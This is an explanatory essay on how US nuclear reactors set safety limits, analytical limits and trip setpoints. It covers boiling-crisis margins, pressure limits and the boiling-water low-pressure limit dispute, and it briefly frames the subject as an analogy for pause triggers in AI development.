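# Safety limits, analytical limits and trip settings in nuclear reactors, and what they would correspond to in a trigger for pausing AI development

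## What reactor limits protect and the order in which they stand

The licence for a nuclear power reactor in the United States sets numerical limits on quantities such as the pressure and temperature of its cooling water. Some of these limits mark the point beyond which engineers can no longer rule out damage to the parts that hold the radioactivity in. Others govern the automatic equipment that shuts the reactor down. Engineers place these well short of the damage limits because instrument readings contain errors and a shutdown takes time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, approves and enforces the limits.

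Some researchers think that AI systems doing AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress. A pause trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that obliges one or more developers to stop or slow AI development, ideally before such an explosion begins. Like a reactor's automatic shutdown, it has to act before irreversible harm occurs, using measurements that are partly wrong. It also takes effect only after a delay, during which the dangerous quantity may keep rising. Reactors are a useful comparison because their engineers have spent decades turning measurement error and delay into explicit margins between limits and settings. The two fields developed separately, however, and reactor engineers have a large advantage because they can calculate and test much of what a core will do.

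### Barriers, process variables and trips

American commercial power reactors use ordinary water to cool their fuel, which consists of ceramic uranium dioxide pellets stacked in long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy. When uranium atoms split, they leave behind fission products, the radioactive fragments that make up most of the hazard. The ceramic retains many of them, and the sealed tube, or fuel cladding, holds the gases and volatile elements that escape from the pellets. The cladding is the first barrier, and it is less than a millimetre thick. It stays intact as long as the water removes heat as fast as the fuel produces it. If a blanket of steam forms on its surface, the metal can heat up within seconds, weaken and react with the steam.

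The second barrier is the reactor coolant pressure boundary, which consists of the steel reactor vessel and the pipes, pumps and valves that keep the water under high pressure. In a pressurised-water reactor the water stays liquid and passes its heat to a separate steam circuit, while in a boiling-water reactor it boils in the vessel and the steam drives the turbine directly. The third barrier, the containment, is a steel or reinforced concrete structure that surrounds the pressure boundary and has to hold the steam and fission products if a pipe breaks.

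A single disturbance can threaten more than one of these barriers. If the turbine suddenly stops taking steam while the core is still at full power, heat builds up. Pressure then rises on the second barrier, the pressure boundary, and the fuel may come closer to overheating inside the first, the cladding. If the pressure boundary then broke, the water that cools the cladding would escape.

Operators cannot see the cladding of a running reactor, so they monitor process variables, which are physical measures of the plant's state such as pressure, temperature, coolant flow, water level and neutron flux (the density of the neutron stream that keeps the chain reaction going, and so a quick indication of power). When one of these moves too far, the protection system trips the reactor. A trip, or scram, is an automatic rapid shutdown using control rods, which absorb neutrons. In a pressurised-water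 reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, and cutting the current lets them fall. In a boiling-water reactor, high-pressure water drives the rods up from below.

The chain reaction dies away within seconds of a trip, but fission products continue to decay and give off heat, roughly 6 or 7 percent of full power at first and falling over time. The plant remains safe only if pumps or natural circulation carry that heat away for a long time afterwards.

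An instrument channel measures a process variable and signals when it passes a preset value. In a pressure channel, for example, a sensor responds to the pressure, a transmitter turns the response into an electrical signal, electronics scale the signal, and a comparator switches when the signal passes the preset value. Each part adds some error and some delay. Designers install several channels for the same variable, often four, and the protection system trips the reactor when two of them switch, so one faulty channel can neither shut the plant down by itself nor block a needed shutdown.

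### Technical specifications

The limits bind the operator because they are part of the licence. Technical specifications are the operating limits and requirements that make up Appendix A of a reactor licence (Lochbaum, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, 2013). The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, stressed in *Technical Specifications for Fuel Reprocessing Plants* (1973) that a licensee cannot change them without prior approval. A utility may change many other things about its plant on its own authority.

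The *Technical specifications* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR 50.36, requires a plant's limits to be derived from its safety analysis report, in which the applicant describes the plant and calculates how it would behave in a set of postulated accidents and disturbances. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, gives an example. If the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch above atmospheric, the technical specifications impose the same limit. The applicant must also submit a summary of the reasons for the specifications, which engineers call the bases. The bases are not part of the specifications, but the NRC's instructors tell trainees to read them before reaching a final conclusion on any related issue.

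The NRC's *Technical Specifications*, a 2025 staff review of NuScale's small reactor design, lists five categories into which the regulation sorts the contents of a reactor's technical specifications. One category contains safety limits, which bound process variables to protect the barriers, and limiting safety system settings, which are settings for automatic protective devices that must act before a variable exceeds its safety limit. Limiting conditions for operation set the lowest equipment capability or performance that safe operation requires. For example, a pump may have to be available while the reactor runs. Surveillance requirements oblige the operator to test, calibrate and inspect equipment so that the limits are met in practice. Design features cover materials and geometry that would significantly affect safety if changed. Administrative controls cover organisation, procedures,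 records, audits and reporting. The regulation also has entries for plants in decommissioning and for notifying the NRC of events.

Regulators took four decades to settle what belongs in the technical specifications. Congress had required these in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and left most of the detail to the regulator. In April 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission proposed to list what they should cover. Price (1961), an assistant director in its licensing division, described the plan to the Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety. An appendix would list the matters that specifications for pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors should generally cover, and lists for other types would follow as experience grew. The proposal was meant to clarify which changes, tests and experiments licensees could carry out when their licences did not provide for them.

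In its rule of 17 December 1968, the Commission asked each applicant to analyse its own plant and identify the items "directly related to maintaining the integrity of the physical barriers designed to contain radioactivity" (reprinted in Federal Register, 1995). The rule also introduced the categories for reactor licences. The problem appears to have been how to choose, from a plant's thousands of characteristics, the ones the licence should fix because preventing accidents or mitigating their consequences depends on them.

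In practice, from 1969 onwards the specifications came to include essentially all the Commission's requirements for operating reactors, partly because no regulation or guide contained clear criteria for leaving anything out. At first each plant had its own custom text, and according to the NRC's training manual, both the texts and how plant staff and inspectors interpreted them varied greatly. Standard texts for each manufacturer's design followed in the 1970s, but the documents kept growing, and applications to amend them increased several-fold. In 1982 the NRC proposed splitting the specifications into a part that needed prior approval for changes and a part that mostly did not. It then deferred the plan, partly because it had trouble defining where to divide them.

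The 1995 amendment addressed this overload. It requires a limiting condition for operation for each item that meets at least one of four criteria:

1. Instruments that detect, and show in the control room, a significant abnormal degradation of the pressure boundary.
2. Process variables, design features and operating restrictions that an accident analysis takes as its starting conditions, where the accident involves the failure of a barrier or a challenge to it.
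3. Equipment on the main path by which the plant copes with such an accident.
4. Equipment that operating experience or probabilistic risk assessment (a calculation of how likely various combinations of failures are, and what would follow) has shown to be significant to public health and safety.

The second criterion matters because an accident analysis begins from a plant in a certain state, for instance with the coolant no hotter than some value. If operators let the coolant run hotter, the analysis no longer describes their plant, and a trip at the right setting might come too late. The third criterion covers the trip channels themselves, so the licence governs both the trip settings and the working order of the equipment.

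Licensees could choose to move requirements that met none of the criteria into documents they controlled. Taylor (1994), in *Proposed Rulemaking Package for 10 CFR 50.36*, assured the Commissioners that this would not let any licensee change a plant's basic operating envelope. The NRC staff excluded safety limits from the process because they judged those limits to be more directly linked to the barriers.

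One industry commenter on the amendment argued that the fourth criterion went beyond adequate protection of the public, the standard behind the other three, and the NRC's own advisory committee wanted a clearer definition of "significant to public health and safety". The NRC replied that the criterion could also cover constraints that add substantial protection beyond the adequate level, and postponed more detailed guidance. Another commenter worried that shorter specifications would weaken enforcement and public participation. The NRC's main reason for the amendment was that overloaded specifications had diverted attention from the important requirements, with an "adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety". A commenter suggested that an impact nobody can quantify might not exist. In the Federal Register, the NRC conceded the limits of its knowledge and went ahead. Its case was plausible,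 but it rested on a judgement about where people direct their attention, and the NRC offered no accident data to support it.

### The order of the limits

Take a variable that is dangerous when high, such as the pressure in the reactor vessel. Starting from the safe end, the levels stand in this order:

1. Normal operation is the range in which the variable moves while the plant produces power as planned.
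2. The nominal trip setpoint is the value to which technicians actually set the instrument channel.
3. The limiting trip setpoint is the least conservative setting that still leaves room, before the analytical limit, for total loop uncertainty, the combined allowance for all errors of the channel.
4. The analytical limit is the value at which the accident analysis assumes that protective action starts.
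5. The safety limit is the value that the variable must not exceed if the barrier is to remain reasonably protected.
6. Actual damage begins somewhere beyond the safety limit, at a point that differs from one component to the next and that nobody knows exactly.

When pressure climbs out of its normal range, a channel with no error trips at the nominal setpoint if it is set there. A channel set at the limiting trip setpoint that reads low by the full uncertainty allowance trips just as the true pressure reaches the analytical limit, as the analysis assumes. The pressure keeps rising while the signal passes through the electronics, the rods move, and the fuel gives up its stored heat. The analysis calculates this overshoot, and the applicant has to show that the peak stays below the safety limit.

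The remaining gaps have other purposes. The gap between normal operation and the nominal setpoint must leave room for ordinary fluctuations, since every needless trip rapidly changes the plant's temperature and pressure and takes its electricity off the grid. The nominal setpoint may equal the limiting setpoint, though engineers usually add some margin between them. Many licences also contain an allowable value, which technicians compare with the setting they find at a periodic test. The gap between the safety limit and actual damage reflects imperfect knowledge of materials and heat transfer, and deliberate caution in design codes.

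For a variable that is dangerous when low, such as the water level above the core, the order is reversed and the trip setpoints lie above the analytical limit. The variable with the safety limit may also differ from the one that trips the reactor. No instrument directly measures how close a fuel rod is to losing its cooling, so the protection system infers it from power, flow, pressure and temperature. The analytical limit and the safety limit may then apply to different quantities, so a calculation is needed to relate them.

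Engineers often state limits on fuel and allowances for instrument error at "95/95", meaning 95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence. For an instrument channel, the probability means that at least 95 percent of the channel's errors fall within the allowance. The confidence reflects the limited test data behind that allowance. If engineers repeated the tests many times and set the allowance the same way each time, it would be too small at most about one time in twenty.

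## Safety limits on fuel and reactor pressure

The Code of Federal Regulations defines a reactor's safety limits as limits on important process variables that are necessary to reasonably protect the integrity of certain physical barriers against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. If a plant exceeds one, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the NRC authorizes it.

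The limits apply to process variables, such as pressure and power, rather than to the state of the barriers themselves. Operators would learn of a crack in the cladding only when fission products appeared in the coolant, after the barrier had failed, whereas a limit on pressure or power can take effect earlier. Setting such a limit requires experiments and calculations to determine how a given pressure or power affects the barrier, and the limit is only as reliable as that work.

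The words "reasonably protect" allow a small chance of damage, which the regulation does not quantify. The NRC uses a statistical criterion for the fuel and relies on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) design code for the pressure boundary. The definition of safety limits for plants that reprocess spent fuel omits "reasonably" and covers the whole physical system that contains the radioactivity.

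"Integrity" means that the barrier still holds the fission products in, even if it has corroded a little. "Certain" means that some barriers may have no safety limit. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005), a model text for many American pressurised-water reactors, has safety limits for the cladding and the pressure boundary but none for the containment, whose pressure is covered by a limiting condition for operation. This is probably because the containment comes under load only after the pressure boundary has leaked, by which time the reactor should already have shut down. The regulation names no particular barrier, so it can also cover reactors whose fuel has no metal cladding.

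### Boiling crisis

In a pressurised-water reactor most of the water stays liquid, but small bubbles can form on the hottest fuel rods. They grow, break away and collapse in the cooler water around them, which carries heat away very effectively. As long as this process, called nucleate boiling, continues, the cladding surface stays only slightly hotter than the boiling point of water at the reactor's pressure.

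If the heat flux (the heat leaving each unit of cladding surface) keeps rising, the bubbles merge into the blanket of steam that lets the cladding overheat. Engineers call this a boiling crisis or, in pressurised-water reactors, usually departure from nucleate boiling. The steam turns the hot zirconium cladding into a weaker oxide, which may crack and let fission products into the coolant.

The departure from nucleate boiling ratio, or DNBR, measures the distance from this point:

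DNBR = heat flux at which the boiling crisis would begin ÷ actual heat flux

A DNBR of 2 means the heat flux at that spot could double before the crisis began, if nothing else changed. Nobody can measure the numerator, the critical heat flux, in a running reactor, so engineers heat bundles of electric rods in test loops until the rod temperature jumps, repeating the test at many pressures, flows and coolant temperatures. They fit a formula, called a correlation, to the results and use it to predict the critical heat flux in the reactor.

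Predictions of the heat flux that triggers a boiling crisis scatter around the measured values, so if the calculated departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR) were exactly 1.0, the odds would be roughly even that the crisis had already begun. The NRC therefore requires a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest rod in the core does not reach the crisis, which puts the minimum DNBR somewhat above 1.

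An illustration with invented but plausible numbers shows how. Suppose that the ratio of measured to predicted critical heat flux averages 1.00 over all the tests, with a standard deviation of 0.09 and normally distributed scatter. If engineers knew that distribution exactly, 95 percent of cases would lie above 1.00 − 1.645 × 0.09, or about 0.85. They know it only from a sample, so they need a larger multiplier to have 95 percent confidence. For 1,000 tests the multiplier is about 1.73, and the minimum DNBR becomes:

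1 ÷ (1.00 − 1.73 × 0.09) = 1.18

With only 20 tests, the multiplier would be about 2.40 and the minimum DNBR 1.28. The fuel would be the same in both cases, and the limit would be stricter only because the engineers had run fewer tests.

The criterion applies to the hottest rod, so a reactor running exactly at the limit would have at most about a one in twenty chance of a boiling crisis on that rod and a far smaller chance on most of the others.

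### Melting at the centre of the fuel

Good cooling at the surface does not protect the middle of a fuel pellet. The pellet generates heat throughout its volume, and uranium dioxide conducts heat poorly, so the centre runs much hotter than the edge. If the pellet's conductivity k were constant and it generated heat evenly, the difference would be:

centre temperature − surface temperature = q′ ÷ (4πk)

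Here q′ is the linear heat rate, the power the rod produces per unit of length. The pellet's radius cancels out. With a conductivity of 3 watts per metre per degree, a stretch of rod producing 40 kilowatts per metre would be about 1,060°C hotter at the centre than at the pellet's surface.

Fresh uranium dioxide melts at roughly 2,800°C. It expands as it melts, and the swollen pellet can push on the cladding until the metal fails. The NRC staff explain in the bases that keeping the peak linear heat rate low enough prevents this. In one passage they say the centre of the hottest pellet must not melt, and in another they ask for 95/95 assurance that it does not. The second version fits the word "reasonably" in the regulation better, because every calculation of a pellet's internal temperature has some error.

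### Why the core limit is a set of curves

Operators cannot read DNBR or the temperature at the centre of a pellet from an instrument. The standard specifications for Westinghouse plants therefore refer to a figure that limits the combination of three process variables, which are the reactor's thermal power, the coolant pressure and the average coolant temperature.

The usual graph plots temperature against power, with a separate curve for each of several pressures. The permitted region lies below the curve. The curves slope down because a core that produces more heat needs cooler water to keep the same margin to a boiling crisis. Curves for higher pressures lie higher because water under more pressure boils at a higher temperature. Raising power at constant temperature could therefore cross the limit. So could a fall in pressure with power and temperature unchanged, because a lower curve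 would then apply.

Four requirements together determine where the curves lie. The first two, described above, are that the DNBR stays above its minimum and that the centre of the fuel does not melt. The third is that the average temperature of the water in the hot leg, the pipe that carries heated coolant from the reactor to the steam generator, stays below the boiling point. Once the water boils, extra heat makes steam without raising the temperature, so the trip that compares temperatures as a proxy for DNBR would become unreliable. The fourth is that the steam content at the core outlet stays within the range for which the DNBR correlation is valid. Beyond that range the fuel might still be well cooled, but the correlation could not be used to show it.

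Refuelling changes the arrangement of fuel in the core, which can change the curves, so the figure is in a separate core operating limits report. The variables can also differ between reactor designs. For Westinghouse's newer AP1000, the NRC's (2014) standard wording combines thermal power and pressure with the temperature in the cold leg, the pipe that returns cooled water to the reactor, instead of the average temperature.

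### The limit on coolant pressure

The pressure limit is simpler to derive. Westinghouse's reactor coolant system has a design pressure of 2,500 pounds per square inch absolute (psia), measured from a vacuum. The ASME code allows pressure in the vessel to exceed the design value by at most 10 percent during a transient, a temporary disturbance of the plant. The limit is therefore 2,500 × 1.10 = 2,750 psia. Plant instruments usually measure pressure above that of the atmosphere (psig), which is about 15 pounds lower, so the limit in those units is 2,735 psig.

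The code for the piping, valves and fittings allows pressure to exceed the design value by a larger margin, 20 percent. The NRC staff applied the stricter allowance to the whole system. Before the reactor first runs, while the core has no fuel, the builders fill every component with water and raise the pressure to 125 percent of the design value.

| Pressure | Share of design pressure | psia | psig |
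|---|---|---|---|
| Design pressure | 100% | 2,500 | 2,485 |
| Safety limit | 110% | 2,750 | 2,735 |
| Allowance for piping, valves and fittings | 120% | 3,000 | 2,985 |
| Hydrostatic test | 125% | 3,125 | 3,110 |

These plants normally run at about 2,235 psig, so the safety limit is 500 psi above normal operating pressure and 375 psi below a pressure the equipment has already withstood.

The high-pressure trip and the safety valves on the reactor coolant system and the steam side keep the plant below the pressure limit. To size the valves on the reactor coolant system, engineers analyse a complete loss of electrical load in which the reactor does not trip directly. They assume that the steam-side safety valves open at their settings, but they do not count on several other devices that would normally help, such as the relief valves and the pressure-reducing spray.

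The NRC staff nevertheless warn in the bases that exceeding the limit "may cause immediate RCS failure", where RCS stands for the reactor coolant system. The hydrostatic test does not contradict this warning, because it takes place before operation, when the steel is new, and neutrons from the core make the vessel wall more brittle over the years. The staff also regard exceeding 2,735 psig during a shutdown as more severe than exceeding it at power, because the vessel may be cooler then and its steel less ductile. The same limit can therefore leave less margin to failure during a shutdown, which is one reason why the specifications also contain separate pressure and temperature limits for heating up and cooling down.

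### The boiling-water counterparts

According to the NRC, a boiling-water reactor has four safety limits, which apply to thermal power at low pressure or low flow, the minimum critical power ratio at higher pressure and flow, coolant pressure, and the water level in the vessel. *License Amendment Request* (2020), from PSEG, which runs the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey, gives typical numbers for the first three.

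In a boiling water reactor, the minimum critical power ratio (MCPR) serves the same purpose as DNBR in a pressurized water reactor. Water boils all the way up the fuel assembly, the bundle of rods that share one channel, and the danger is that the film of liquid on a rod dries out. Engineers call the onset of this drying boiling transition. Whether it occurs depends on how much heat the whole assembly has put into the water, so the ratio divides the assembly's critical power, at which boiling transition would begin, by its actual power. Hope Creek's safety limit is 1.07, so the assembly closest to boiling transition must keep its critical power at least 7 percent above its actual power.

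Two statistical definitions are in use. The older one is in the standard bases, which the plant owners' Technical Specifications Task Force reproduced in *Bases Change to Address GE Part 21 SC05-03* (2006). It sets the ratio so that more than 99.9 percent of the rods in the core should avoid boiling transition, after allowing for all uncertainties. In a core with 60,000 rods, dozens could still undergo boiling transition. Hope Creek uses a newer definition, which requires 95/95 assurance (95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence) and depends on the type of fuel rather than on how the core is loaded.

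Operators must also observe a higher operating limit on the same ratio. Engineers calculate it by combining the safety limit with the largest drop in the ratio that any analysed transient causes, as the NRC describes. If the worst transient lowered the ratio by 0.20, a plant with a safety limit of 1.07 would have to operate at about 1.27 or above. The operating limit is a limiting condition for operation, set so that the ratio does not fall below the safety limit during the transient.

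Hope Creek's pressure limit is 1,325 psig, measured in the steam dome, the space above the water at the top of the vessel. Pressure is somewhat higher at the bottom because of the water's weight, so the dome limit has to be lower than the pressure allowed there.

The standard water level limit requires the water to stay above the top of the fuel. It matters most after shutdown, when the fuel still produces decay heat and a falling water level would reduce cooling. The staff chose the top of the fuel partly because operators can monitor it.

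### How far a safety limit lies from damage

For most of these limits, the bases describe a gap between the limit and the point where the barrier fails. The gap is clearest for the water level limit. The staff expect that cladding could perforate if the water fell below two thirds of the core's height, so the limit leaves a margin of roughly 4 feet in a core about 12 feet tall. The NRC adopted that margin to give operators time to act.

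The critical power limit, by contrast, is based on the onset of boiling transition, which according to the standard bases "would not result in damage to BWR fuel rods" (BWR stands for boiling-water reactor). Engineers adopted it as a "convenient limit" because they cannot observe the conditions that do damage fuel. Tests by the NRC and private organisations indicate that boiling-water fuel can survive for an extended period in boiling transition. There are therefore two margins, one between the limit of 1.07 and the ratio of 1.0 at which boiling transition is expected, and another of uncertain size between boiling transition and failed cladding.

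If a plant stays within a safety limit, the analysis predicts no significant fuel damage. Exceeding the limit does not necessarily damage the fuel, but damage cannot be ruled out without a new analysis. The staff warn that exceeding a limit may damage fuel and could lead to releases above the regulatory limits.

"No damage" here allows for some cladding to crack from corrosion or ordinary use over its life, according to the bases for Hope Creek. Leakage from these cracks builds up slowly, and operators can measure it. Leakage from perforation by overheating is just as measurable, but it signals a threshold beyond which more heat could break down the cladding on a large scale. The limit is meant to keep the core away from that threshold. This fits the regulation's use of the word "integrity", since a few leaking rods are a maintenance problem, while widespread overheating would remove the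 first barrier.

### Fuel design limits and safety limits

The General Design Criteria are the NRC's basic design requirements for water-cooled plants. Criterion 10 requires designers to leave enough margin that the fuel stays within "specified acceptable fuel design limits" during normal operation and anticipated operational occurrences, which are disturbances, such as losing the turbine, that are expected at least once in a plant's lifetime.

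Fuel design limits describe what must not happen to the fuel. For the Westinghouse plants, they are the two criteria given above: 95/95 assurance against a boiling crisis on the hottest rod, and no melting at the centre of the hottest pellet. Safety limits translate those criteria into plant conditions that operators can check, such as the curves of power, pressure and temperature. The NRC staff write that they established the core safety limits to prevent violation of the fuel design criteria.

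Before the plant runs, an applicant has to show by analysis that the design stays within the fuel design limits. Once it is running, the operator has to keep the plant within the safety limits, whatever the analysis predicted. The pressure limit has no counterpart in Criterion 10 because it protects the steel. It is based on other criteria, which concern the pressure boundary.

If the safety limits are too loose, a plant could overheat its fuel without violating its licence, and if they are stricter than the fuel requires, it could violate its licence while the fuel is in no danger. The latter happened with the low-pressure limit for boiling-water reactors.

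### A limit that marked the edge of the test data

General Electric's formulas for critical power were based on tests at pressures of 785 psig and above and at core flows of at least 10 percent of the rated value. Below either value, engineers could not rely on the formulas to calculate the critical power ratio, so the specifications capped the reactor's power at 25 percent of its rated value instead of limiting that ratio. Hope Creek's cap is 24 percent.

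Engineers justified the cap with a simpler argument. The weight of the water outside the fuel channels always drives water through each assembly with more than 4.5 psi. A flow of 28,000 pounds per hour needs only about 3.5 psi, almost regardless of the assembly's power, so the real flow must be higher. Full-scale tests at pressures from atmospheric up to 800 psia showed that an assembly with a flow of 28,000 pounds per hour could produce about 3.35 megawatts before boiling transition. Allowing for uneven power across the core, that corresponds to more than 50 percent of rated power, or about twice the cap.

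On 29 March 2005 General Electric reported a problem with this limit under Part 21, the NRC rule that requires suppliers to disclose defects. The NRC's *Part 21 Reports* lists the report as "Potential to Exceed Low Pressure Technical Specification Safety Limit". The problem appeared in a new analysis of an ordinary fault, in which the device that regulates steam pressure fails and opens the turbine's valves too far.

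The reactor then loses pressure quickly, and steam bubbles form throughout the core and push the water level up. General Electric's earlier methods had predicted that the level would rise far enough to trip the turbine, which would trip the reactor. The newer methods predicted a smaller rise, so pressure would keep falling until the valves in the main steam lines closed automatically, which would trip the reactor. By then the pressure could have fallen below 785 psig with power still above 25 percent. According to the Technical Specifications Task Force, this would last only seconds.

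The fuel would be further from boiling transition at that moment than before the fault. Steam slows fewer neutrons than liquid water does, so the extra steam weakens the chain reaction and power falls. The critical power rises, because boiling a given mass of water takes more heat at lower pressure. According to steam tables, it takes about 650 British thermal units per pound at 1,000 psia and about 732 at 600 psia, an increase of some 13 percent. Both changes raise the ratio of critical power to actual power. General Electric said that the limit was meant to protect the fuel during startup, when a plant might otherwise stay at low pressure and high power.

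In July 2006 the task force proposed adding a statement to the bases that the limit did not apply to brief losses of pressure, while leaving the limit itself unchanged. Plants could have adopted this without a licence amendment. The NRC refused in August 2007, according to *The Race to Resolve the Boiling Water Reactor Safety Limit Problem*, a critical history from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The NRC's legal ground was that an exception to a safety limit has to be in the technical specifications, because the bases cannot relax them. Its staff also worried that in some losses of pressure near full power "there may be enough bundle stored energy to cause some fuel damage", and that operators might have too little time to act if there was no automatic trip.

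Sources disagree about how serious that worry is. PSEG cites the same refusal letter as recognising that the brief excursion does not threaten the cladding. Both accounts may be fair, since General Electric's case was a specific fault that ends in an automatic trip, while the staff were apparently thinking of a wider set of events. UCS accepted that General Electric had not shown that fuel would be damaged. It objected that the analyses behind the critical power limit had never covered high power at low pressure, so nobody could rely on that limit to protect the fuel if a plant entered that region. That is a sound reason to require new tests or analysis, but it is weaker evidence of actual danger, because the physics suggests that falling pressure reduces the danger.

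The plants' owners eventually lowered the pressure value. The NRC received the first request on 31 December 2012 and issued the first amendment, for the two Hatch units in Georgia, on 20 October 2014, more than nine years after General Electric's report. By the end of October 2017 it had approved amendments for 28 of the 34 boiling-water reactors on UCS's list. All had started at 785 psig. The value fell to about 685 psig at most of them, 585 psig at the three Browns Ferry units and 557 psig at the two Susquehanna units.

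Hope Creek was one of the six without an amendment, and in September 2020 PSEG asked to lower its limit from 785 psig to 585 psig. PSEG explained that 785 psig reflected the pressure range of the original tests on older fuel. The limit had stayed the same even though later fuel types had been tested at lower pressures. To support the new value, General Electric's successor company checked whether the formulas for Hope Creek's fuel could predict low-pressure test results for a newer fuel. It found the accuracy acceptable, though this still involved some extrapolation between fuel types.

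PSEG considered raising the pressure at which the steam line valves close, so that the trip would come sooner. It rejected this because the valves would then also be more likely to close after ordinary trips, cutting the reactor off from the condenser that normally removes its heat. Keeping the old limit this way would have made the plant harder to manage after a trip, even though the fuel did not need that limit during this fault. Lowering the limit to 685 psig, as the owners' group had recommended, would not have been enough, because PSEG's analysis showed that pressure could briefly fall below that too.

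## Analytical limits in the accident analysis

When the steam pressure regulator fails at a boiling-water plant such as Hope Creek, pressure keeps falling for a while after the steam line valves start to close. Because protective actions take time to work, a shutdown that started exactly at a safety limit would come too late. Accident analysts therefore also use an analytical limit, which is the value of a process variable at which they assume that protective action starts. Analysts use it in their calculations, but technicians do not set instruments to it and operators do not use it to run the plant.

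### A term from outside the regulation

The term "analytical limit" does not appear in 10 CFR 50.36. For a variable with a safety limit, the regulation requires a setting at which "automatic protective action will correct the abnormal situation before a safety limit is exceeded". To meet this requirement, a variable such as pressure has to start falling before it reaches the safety limit. A trip that only starts before then may not be enough, so engineers have to work out how much earlier it must start.

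They do this in two calculations that both start from the analytical limit. Accident analysts calculate how much further the variable moves, to check that it stops short of the safety limit. Instrument engineers work back towards normal operation, subtracting instrument error to find the least conservative setting they can allow. Neither group needs the other's specialist knowledge, such as how fast a fuel pellet cools or how a pressure transmitter drifts.

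The safety analysis and the setpoint calculation should between them count each delay once. A change in pressure takes time to travel along the tube to the sensor, for example, and a large valve takes time to move. In draft guide DG-1141, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), NRC staff asked instrument engineers to account for such delays and to describe briefly how the safety analysis had covered any it already included. If both calculations left out a delay, the trip would come later than anyone had calculated, and if both counted it, the plant would needlessly lose operating room.

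The term "analytical limit" comes from safety analysis reports and from ANSI/ISA 67.04.01, the industry standard for trip settings. The standard grew out of a subcommittee that the Instrument Society of America (now the International Society of Automation, or ISA) formed in 1975 to study why settings drifted. The NRC endorsed the 1994 edition in 1999 and declined to endorse the 2000 edition. *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), an NRC guide, endorses the 2018 edition. Such guides describe methods that the NRC staff will accept, but a licensee may justify a different one.

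No regulation defines the vocabulary, so usage varies from plant to plant, as the staff noted in DG-1141. Hutchins (2014), *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141*, was submitted on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organisation. It includes comments from DTE, a Michigan utility, which spelled out AL as "allowable limit" in one entry and wrote about analytical limits in another. DTE also took a slightly different definition of the analytical limit from its reactor supplier's method. The staff define it as the point at which an analysis assumes that action begins, while DTE described it as a value established to prevent the variable from reaching the safety limit. The staff's definition covers every trip in an accident analysis, including those for variables that have no safety limit of their own.

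### What happens after the signal

Suppose that pressure reaches the analytical limit and the protection system responds as the analysts assume. The sensor and electronics take a fraction of a second to register and process the change. Breakers then cut the current to the magnets holding the rods, and the rods drop after the moment it takes the magnetic field to decay. They take another two or three seconds to fall through the core. The first part of the fall has little effect because the rods enter at the top, where there are few neutrons to absorb.

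The fuel keeps releasing heat even when the chain reaction has nearly stopped. A large Westinghouse core holds about 100 tonnes of uranium dioxide, and at full power the fuel is on average about 400°C hotter than the water around it. Each kilogram releases about 300 joules for every degree it cools, so the pellets hold roughly 12 billion joules of extra heat. A core of 3,400 megawatts takes about 3.5 seconds to produce that much. The water has to absorb this heat as well as the decay heat, however quickly the control rods go in.

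The distance that the variable travels beyond the analytical limit is the overshoot. A rough formula is:

overshoot ≈ rate of change × delay + further change while the rods fall and the fuel cools

The delay is nearly the same for every disturbance, but the rate of change varies. If pressure rises by 5 pounds per square inch (psi) each second, a two-second delay adds 10 psi. If it rises by 50 psi each second, the delay adds 100 psi. The protection system has one setting for both cases, so engineers have to test the analytical limit against the fastest disturbance for which the plant relies on that trip. The same limit leaves extra margin for slower disturbances.

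### A loss of load in a Westinghouse plant

In a pressurised-water reactor, the pressuriser controls the pressure. It is a tall tank connected to one of the hot legs, with water in its lower part and steam above. Electric heaters raise the pressure by boiling some of the water, and a spray of cooler water lowers it by condensing some of the steam.

When a fault cuts the plant off from the grid at full power, called a loss of load, the turbine no longer has anything to drive. Its control valves close fast to keep it from speeding up dangerously. A related fault, the turbine trip, closes a second set of valves, the stop valves. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which describes its newer design, gives their closing time as about 0.15 seconds. This makes the turbine trip slightly worse than the loss of load, because the coolant loses its means of getting rid of heat a little sooner.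 The same protection is available for both faults.

Steam that cannot leave the steam generators raises their pressure and temperature. The reactor coolant then transfers less heat to them, while the core still produces full power. The coolant warms and expands, pushing water up into the pressuriser, where it compresses the steam and raises the pressure throughout the reactor coolant system.

Normally the protection system would trip the reactor as soon as the turbine tripped, and relief valves on the pressuriser would open early enough to avoid a high-pressure trip. To find the highest credible peak pressure, analysts ignore both of these and the pressuriser spray, as they do when sizing the safety valves. In the analysis, the reactor therefore trips on high pressure.

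The analysts also choose values for physical properties that make the peak higher. When fuel heats up, the uranium-238 in it absorbs more neutrons, which holds the power down. The analysts assume the weakest plausible value of this effect and may weaken it by a further 10 percent. Warmer coolant usually lowers the power too, and they assume the least helpful value of that effect for a reactor at full power. They also assume the reactor trips as late as the instruments allow.

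The following example uses three standard pressures for Westinghouse plants: the normal operating pressure of 2,235 psig, the 2,485 psig at which the safety valves open, and the safety limit of 2,735 psig. The other numbers are invented but realistic. The analytical limit is 2,410 psig, the pressure is rising by 50 psi per second when it reaches that limit, and the rods start to move two seconds later. For simplicity, the example assumes that the open safety valves halve the rate of rise and that the pressure stops rising 1.5 seconds after the rods begin to fall.

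| Time after the turbine valves close | Event | Pressure in the pressuriser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Steam flow stops | 2,235 psig |
| 6.0 s | Pressure reaches the analytical limit | 2,410 psig |
| 7.5 s | Safety valves open | 2,485 psig |
| 8.0 s | Rods begin to fall | about 2,498 psig |
| 9.5 s | Pressure peaks | 2,535 psig |

The pressure in the pressuriser has peaked 125 psi above the analytical limit. The safety limit applies to the whole coolant system, however, and pressure is highest near the outlets of the coolant pumps, which push the water round the circuit. If the pressure there is 70 psi higher than in the pressuriser, it reaches 2,605 psig, which is 130 psi below the safety limit.

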